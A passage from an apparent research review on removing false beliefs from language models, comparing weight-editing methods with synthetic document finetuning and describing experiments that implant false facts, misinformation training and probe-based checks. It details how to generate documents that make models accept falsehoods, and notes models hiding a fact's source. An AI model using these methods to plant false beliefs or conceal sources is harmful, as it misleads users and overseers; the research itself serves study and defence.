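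The researchers' own method, CRANE, retrieves the new fact instead of editing weights for each fact. It trains the model to follow the retrieved fact even when the image disagrees, which worked in 96.9% of the conflicting cases. Like other models trained to trust supplied text, the model will also follow wrong facts. The study didn't test ROME or MEMIT, so its results don't show how those methods affect a reasoning model.

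*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) tested ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit on the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, using realistic updates that gave companies new chief executives and governments new officials. The edited model gave the new answer to 90% to 97% of direct questions, but it correctly answered a much smaller share of the questions that depended on the updated fact without asking for it.

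Gao and colleagues propose training a model on questions that require the new fact as an intermediate step. For an update that makes Robert Sterling the chief executive of McDonald's, a language model writes a short background story. The model being updated then generates questions such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" One copy answers with the story in its prompt. A second copy, usually without the story, is trained to match the first copy's output probabilities by adjusting a small set of added weights.

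The table gives accuracy when the models answered without writing out their reasoning. The last column comes from a separate set of questions that each depend on two or three new facts.

| Method | Reworded question | Multi-step question | Several new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7% | 3.0% | 13.5% |
| MEMIT | 61.7% | 3.6% | 15.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 4.3% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100% | 86.5% | 36.5% |
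| Two-copy training on direct questions | 98.2% | 88.7% | 62.5% |
| Two-copy training on multi-step questions | 99.4% | 93.8% | 71.9% |

Even simple fine-tuning reached 86.5% on ordinary multi-step questions, so most of the improvement there came from training on many examples instead of rewriting a single layer. The special questions mattered more when the model had to combine several new facts. In these updates, Gao and colleagues gave companies and governments invented leaders, so the model had learned nothing about the new leaders that could conflict with the updates. It had learned about the previous office-holders, which makes the task similar to correcting an outdated answer.

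### A favourable case

Editing seems to work better when the goal is to suppress a recognisable kind of mistake. Language models that recommend software packages sometimes invent plausible names, which is a security risk because an attacker can publish a malicious package under one of those names. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called BOUND to reduce these inventions. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had recommended the real packages cffi and iris and the invented packages ecmwfr and pyeawr.

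BOUND first finds the parts of the model that most affect its preference for invented package names over real ones. It then trains small sets of added weights in those parts to make the real names in the original answer more probable and the invented ones less probable, while keeping other predictions close to the original model's. The added weights take up 731 kilobytes on average. Across three models, the share of recommended packages that did not exist fell by 79.9% on the prompts used for editing and by 65.4% on new prompts.

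The effect carried over only partly to other tasks. The share of invented packages fell by 34.0% when the models recommended installation commands and by 12.8% when they wrote code.

This task is easier than correcting Obama's birthplace. The researchers could check names automatically against package registries, so they could collect many errors without asking experts. The edit also doesn't have to install a particular answer, because leaving out an invented name is already an improvement. Invented names may share features that a model can learn to avoid, which would explain the improvement on new prompts. Isolated false beliefs about people or places don't share such features. The result is also weak evidence about memorised falsehoods, since many invented names are probably guesses.

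### Whether firmly held or implausible facts resist editing

Intuitively, a belief the model has learned from thousands of documents should be harder to replace than a guess, and an implausible new fact should be harder to insert than a plausible one. The evidence on both points is indirect.

Averaged over methods and models, edits in the realistic tests by Yang and colleagues succeeded 55.7% of the time on CounterFact, which replaces true facts with false ones, and 38.9% of the time on real errors. If implausible edits were harder, one would expect the lower rate on CounterFact. The comparison is weak, however, because CounterFact's prompts are simpler and more uniform than real questions. Gao and colleagues found no consistent pattern when they compared their realistic updates with counterfactual ones. On direct questions, the counterfactual edits succeeded slightly more often with MEMIT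 (93% compared with 91%) and AlphaEdit (98% compared with 97%), but less often with ROME (78% compared with 90%).

Implausibility may matter more for whether the model accepts the new fact after the edit. In the true-or-false test by Liu and colleagues, Qwen accepted 46% to 55% of the edited facts from ZsRE, a dataset often used to insert correct answers, and 27% to 37% of those from Multi-CounterFact, whose edits are false. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of plausibility, because a model may accept many true statements without any editing. Studies of synthetic document finetuning, which retrains a model on many generated texts, have examined plausibility more directly.

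None of these experiments measured how firmly the model held its old answer and then compared editing success rates. Xie and colleagues began with facts that the unedited model had answered correctly, and showed that the old answers could return. They had no comparison group of weakly held answers, so their results can't show whether firmly held ones return more often. Researchers could make that comparison using the errors in HalluEditBench and in the tests by Yang and colleagues, by asking each question repeatedly before editing and separating the answers that never changed from those that did.

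## Whether retraining replaces a false belief

Unlike weight editing, retraining adjusts the weights by training the model on new text, much as pretraining does. It takes more computation, but it might also correct the answers to related questions, where edits did badly. The most thoroughly tested method is synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on thousands of generated documents that all treat a chosen fact as true.

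Researchers developed this method mainly to make models accept false statements, for example to see how a model behaves when it has no reason to think anyone is testing it. Most of the evidence on how well retraining could implant a correction therefore comes from experiments that implanted falsehoods.

### How the documents are made

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a chosen claim is true. One such claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A language model listed types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, proposed specific documents of each type, then wrote and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost roughly $80 per claim.

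The researchers mixed these synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web documents and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, adjusting only a small set of added weights. They began each synthetic document with a short tag that the model did not have to predict. Without the web text and the tag, the model tended to mention the implanted fact in answers to questions that had little to do with it.

Varied documents might change more than an edit does because they use the fact in different ways. A model needs more than a link between "cake" and "450" to predict the text of a recipe, an oven manual and a safety notice for bakery staff. Slocum and colleagues tested this by varying the number of different prompts used to generate a fixed total of 40,000 documents. The least varied set only paraphrased the original description. More variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct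 questions, but it greatly improved answers that required reasoning from the fact. By analogy, a model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of "Obama was born in Honolulu" might give his birthplace correctly but still leave him out of a list of presidents born in Hawaii.

The documents also had to support the fact clearly and consistently. Their realism mattered much less, as did the apparent authority of the people and institutions they cited.

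### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define "belief depth" as how much an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. They implanted 24 false facts and compared training on synthetic documents with two other methods. One was a persuasive system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), for which they used the best of 20 prompts for each fact. The other was AlphaEdit, for which they split each fact's description into single-sentence edits.

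They first tested whether the models used a fact in related reasoning. For the cake example, they asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Models usually applied the false fact if it came from synthetic documents or the prompt, but not if it came from AlphaEdit. This comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it links one short subject to one short answer, and many of the implanted facts were detailed stories that don't fit that form.

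Training on synthetic documents can fail this test too. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report that their models often recalled an implanted fact when asked about it but did not use it in tasks. Documents that closely resembled the eventual task helped. Some models also became worse at ending their answers. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, trailed off into gibberish in 2% to 10% of its outputs.

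Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the models kept the beliefs when challenged. They asked the models to find errors in a text that stated the implanted fact, told them that their recent training had included something false, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Models given the fact only in a prompt often abandoned it. Those trained on synthetic documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Extra reasoning made almost no difference. Qwen3-32B changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, even when instructed to look for contradictions.

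A model that keeps asserting a fact when challenged might only be pretending to believe it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* showed that a model told to pretend that a false fact was true scored 100% on four earlier measures of belief. Slocum and colleagues later found that pretending worked well on direct questions but failed when they told the model to scrutinise its own reasoning. The models trained on synthetic documents mostly passed that check, which is some evidence that they were not pretending.

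The last test applied a probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, to the models' internal representations. The probe usually classified the implanted fact as true and the original fact as false. But it did the same for facts that came only from the prompt, which the models readily gave up when challenged. The probe's output therefore seems to show which version of a fact a model is currently using, not how firmly it holds that version.

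A stricter version of this test used 60 facts and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and left the other 20 alone. They trained each probe on 59 facts and tested it on the remaining one, so a probe could succeed only by finding a difference between true and false statements that held across subjects. The table shows the results for facts implanted with synthetic documents.

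| Type of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually kept | Missed all of them |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually kept | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually kept | Detected them |
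| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often abandoned | Detected them |

The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The training had evidently not erased the true inverse-square law, and the model used one law or the other depending on the question.

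Detection by the stricter probe is weaker evidence that the model disbelieves a claim, because the probe may have detected a trace of the synthetic documents' style. Those documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

### False facts placed in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for each fact or set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would accept any fact stated in a marked section of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents covering up to 10,000 facts, most of them false, and put each document's fact in that section before the document. They then gave the model false facts it had never seen.

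The "belief rate" is the share of answers that follow the supplied fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The original model's rate was low partly because answers that mention the prompt don't count. In a smaller test, 30% of the original model's answers followed the supplied fact, but only 8% did so without mentioning the prompt. Someone using a prompt to correct an error would probably want the model to mention it, so a higher belief rate is not always an improvement.

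The new beliefs were also less firm than those produced by training on each fact separately. The models gave them up more often when a user said that authoritative sources contradicted them.

To look for signs of disbelief, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into words the model is inclined to produce. When the original model used a false fact, words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. In the trained model, these words appeared about as rarely as they did for true facts. The training therefore seems to have weakened the original model's internal signal that a fact is false.

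These results are limited because the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. In one version, the researchers also used reinforcement learning to penalise any mention of the prompt, which they warn may have taught the model to hide the source without strengthening its belief.

### Why plausible falsehoods are easy to implant

Retraining, like pretraining, rewards a model for matching the training text whether or not that text is true, so it can implant either a correction or an error.

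In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, falsehoods were easier to implant when the original model gave them a higher probability in a multiple-choice question. This probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. The plausible falsehoods were also the ones that the stricter probe missed. This fits the view that a model's internal signals mainly reflect what it has learned rather than what is true.

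Even an explicit warning did little to stop the models from adopting a false belief. The researchers opened every document with a statement that it was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. This weakened the implanted belief only when it contradicted basic knowledge, although the models could recognise the documents as false when asked about them directly. Documents written to correct an error would therefore probably work better if they stated the right answer throughout instead of repeating the wrong one under a warning.

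The implications for memorised false answers are less clear. A true correction usually fits the rest of what a model has learned, which should make it easier to implant than a false law of gravity. But a model that has firmly memorised an error gives the right answer a low probability, and low probability predicted failure. For example, a model might give Chicago a 95% probability of being Obama's birthplace and Honolulu only 5%, even though Honolulu contradicts almost nothing else the model has learned. The least plausible facts in these experiments tended both to have a low probability and to conflict with the model's other knowledge, so the results don't show which matters more.

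### What a model keeps from false posts

*Misinformation Without Triggers* examines what a model learns from real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales, Australia, had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that season's bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action, which included cautions, against 183 people, and had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

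The researchers trained copies of a Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. They ran each kind of training three times, and the false posts made up less than 2% of the text. They then gave every model 12 requests for summaries, opinions or briefings about the fires, ten of which did not mention arson. The claim that police had made arrests for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, 3 of 36 from those trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 from those trained on neutral text.

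Only seven of the 15 false accounts gave the injected number, 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133. A search for 183 would have missed eight false accounts, and it could also have flagged true statements, because 183 people did face legal action.

The researchers wrote new passages that paired each of the two numbers with each of the two descriptions, so that they could test the number and the description separately. Each row of the table covers 12 answers.

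| Number in the passages | Description in the passages | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges over allegedly deliberate fires | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 7 | 0 |
| 183 | Charges over allegedly deliberate fires | 0 | 5 |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 8 | 5 |

The models learned the number and the story separately. They still learned the false story from passages that gave the correct number but described the charges as arrests for arson.

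The corrected posts only partly worked. Models trained on them rarely answered that there had been arson arrests, but half of their answers gave the wrong number of people charged, often 14. The corrections replaced the false posts in training rather than following them, so the experiment shows how to avoid teaching a model a falsehood but not how to remove one it has already learned.

### Adding a belief and removing one

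Another experiment in *Misinformation Without Triggers* tested whether further training could remove false answers. The researchers first trained small Qwen models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France. After further training on text that did not mention the affected countries, the number of prompts that produced false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on true statements suppressed the false answers.

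Corrected models could give the right answer without having fully recovered. In the most severe case, where false statements had replaced the true ones in the earlier training, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. The researchers then tested them with a game of seven yes-or-no questions about which groups of cities contained the capital, and a fixed rule used the answers to choose one of eight cities. The choice was right in 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models that received the same correction without the earlier false training reached 88.4%.

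The models' yes-or-no answers had become almost random. The models had not simply returned to the old belief, because the rule chose the false capital in only 25 of 825 games. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, which is closer to what happens on the web, the corrected models still reached 82.7%.

Contradicting what a model has stored may do more harm than adding to it. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025, *In Praise of Stubbornness*) taught older GPT models 2,000 facts and then 1,000 more. The models kept most of the earlier facts when the later ones were entirely new, but lost many, including unrelated ones, when the later ones contradicted what the models had already stored. Correcting a memorised false answer also contradicts something the model has stored, so it may cause similar losses, although the contradictions in this test were themselves false.

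Newer models show similar side effects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, fine-tuned four models with 2 to 31 billion weights on changed facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France. They then tested the models on facts linked to the changed ones through shared people, places or things. The models now gave wrong answers for about 36% of the linked facts they had previously answered correctly. Errors were more likely on facts whose answer was shared by many other facts. Training the models to keep their original answers on a small set of such facts reduced the errors.

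Some of this damage may come from further training of any kind. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, training Qwen3.5-9B on false capitals lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.4 percentage points. Training it on true capitals lowered the score almost as much (0.3 points less).

Retraining can also leave a model giving the old answer to some reworded questions. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning on a new fact, Qwen3-4B still gave the outdated answer to 9.8% of reworded questions from CounterFact. A training method designed to suppress old answers reduced this to 1.3%.

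Almost none of this work starts from false answers that a model acquired in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues mostly replaced true knowledge with falsehoods, or added events that the model could not have known about. In the experiment with capitals, the researchers removed falsehoods they had recently added. The studies of real errors in the previous section used edits or brief fine-tuning rather than training on thousands of varied documents.

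Results from these experiments may not carry over to memorised false answers. Everything else a model has learned about physics supports the true law of gravity, while little besides Obama's strong association with Chicago supports the claim that he was born there, so the false birthplace could be easier to replace. But the true law resurfaced when the question changed, and a memorised false answer might do the same after a correction that seemed to have worked.
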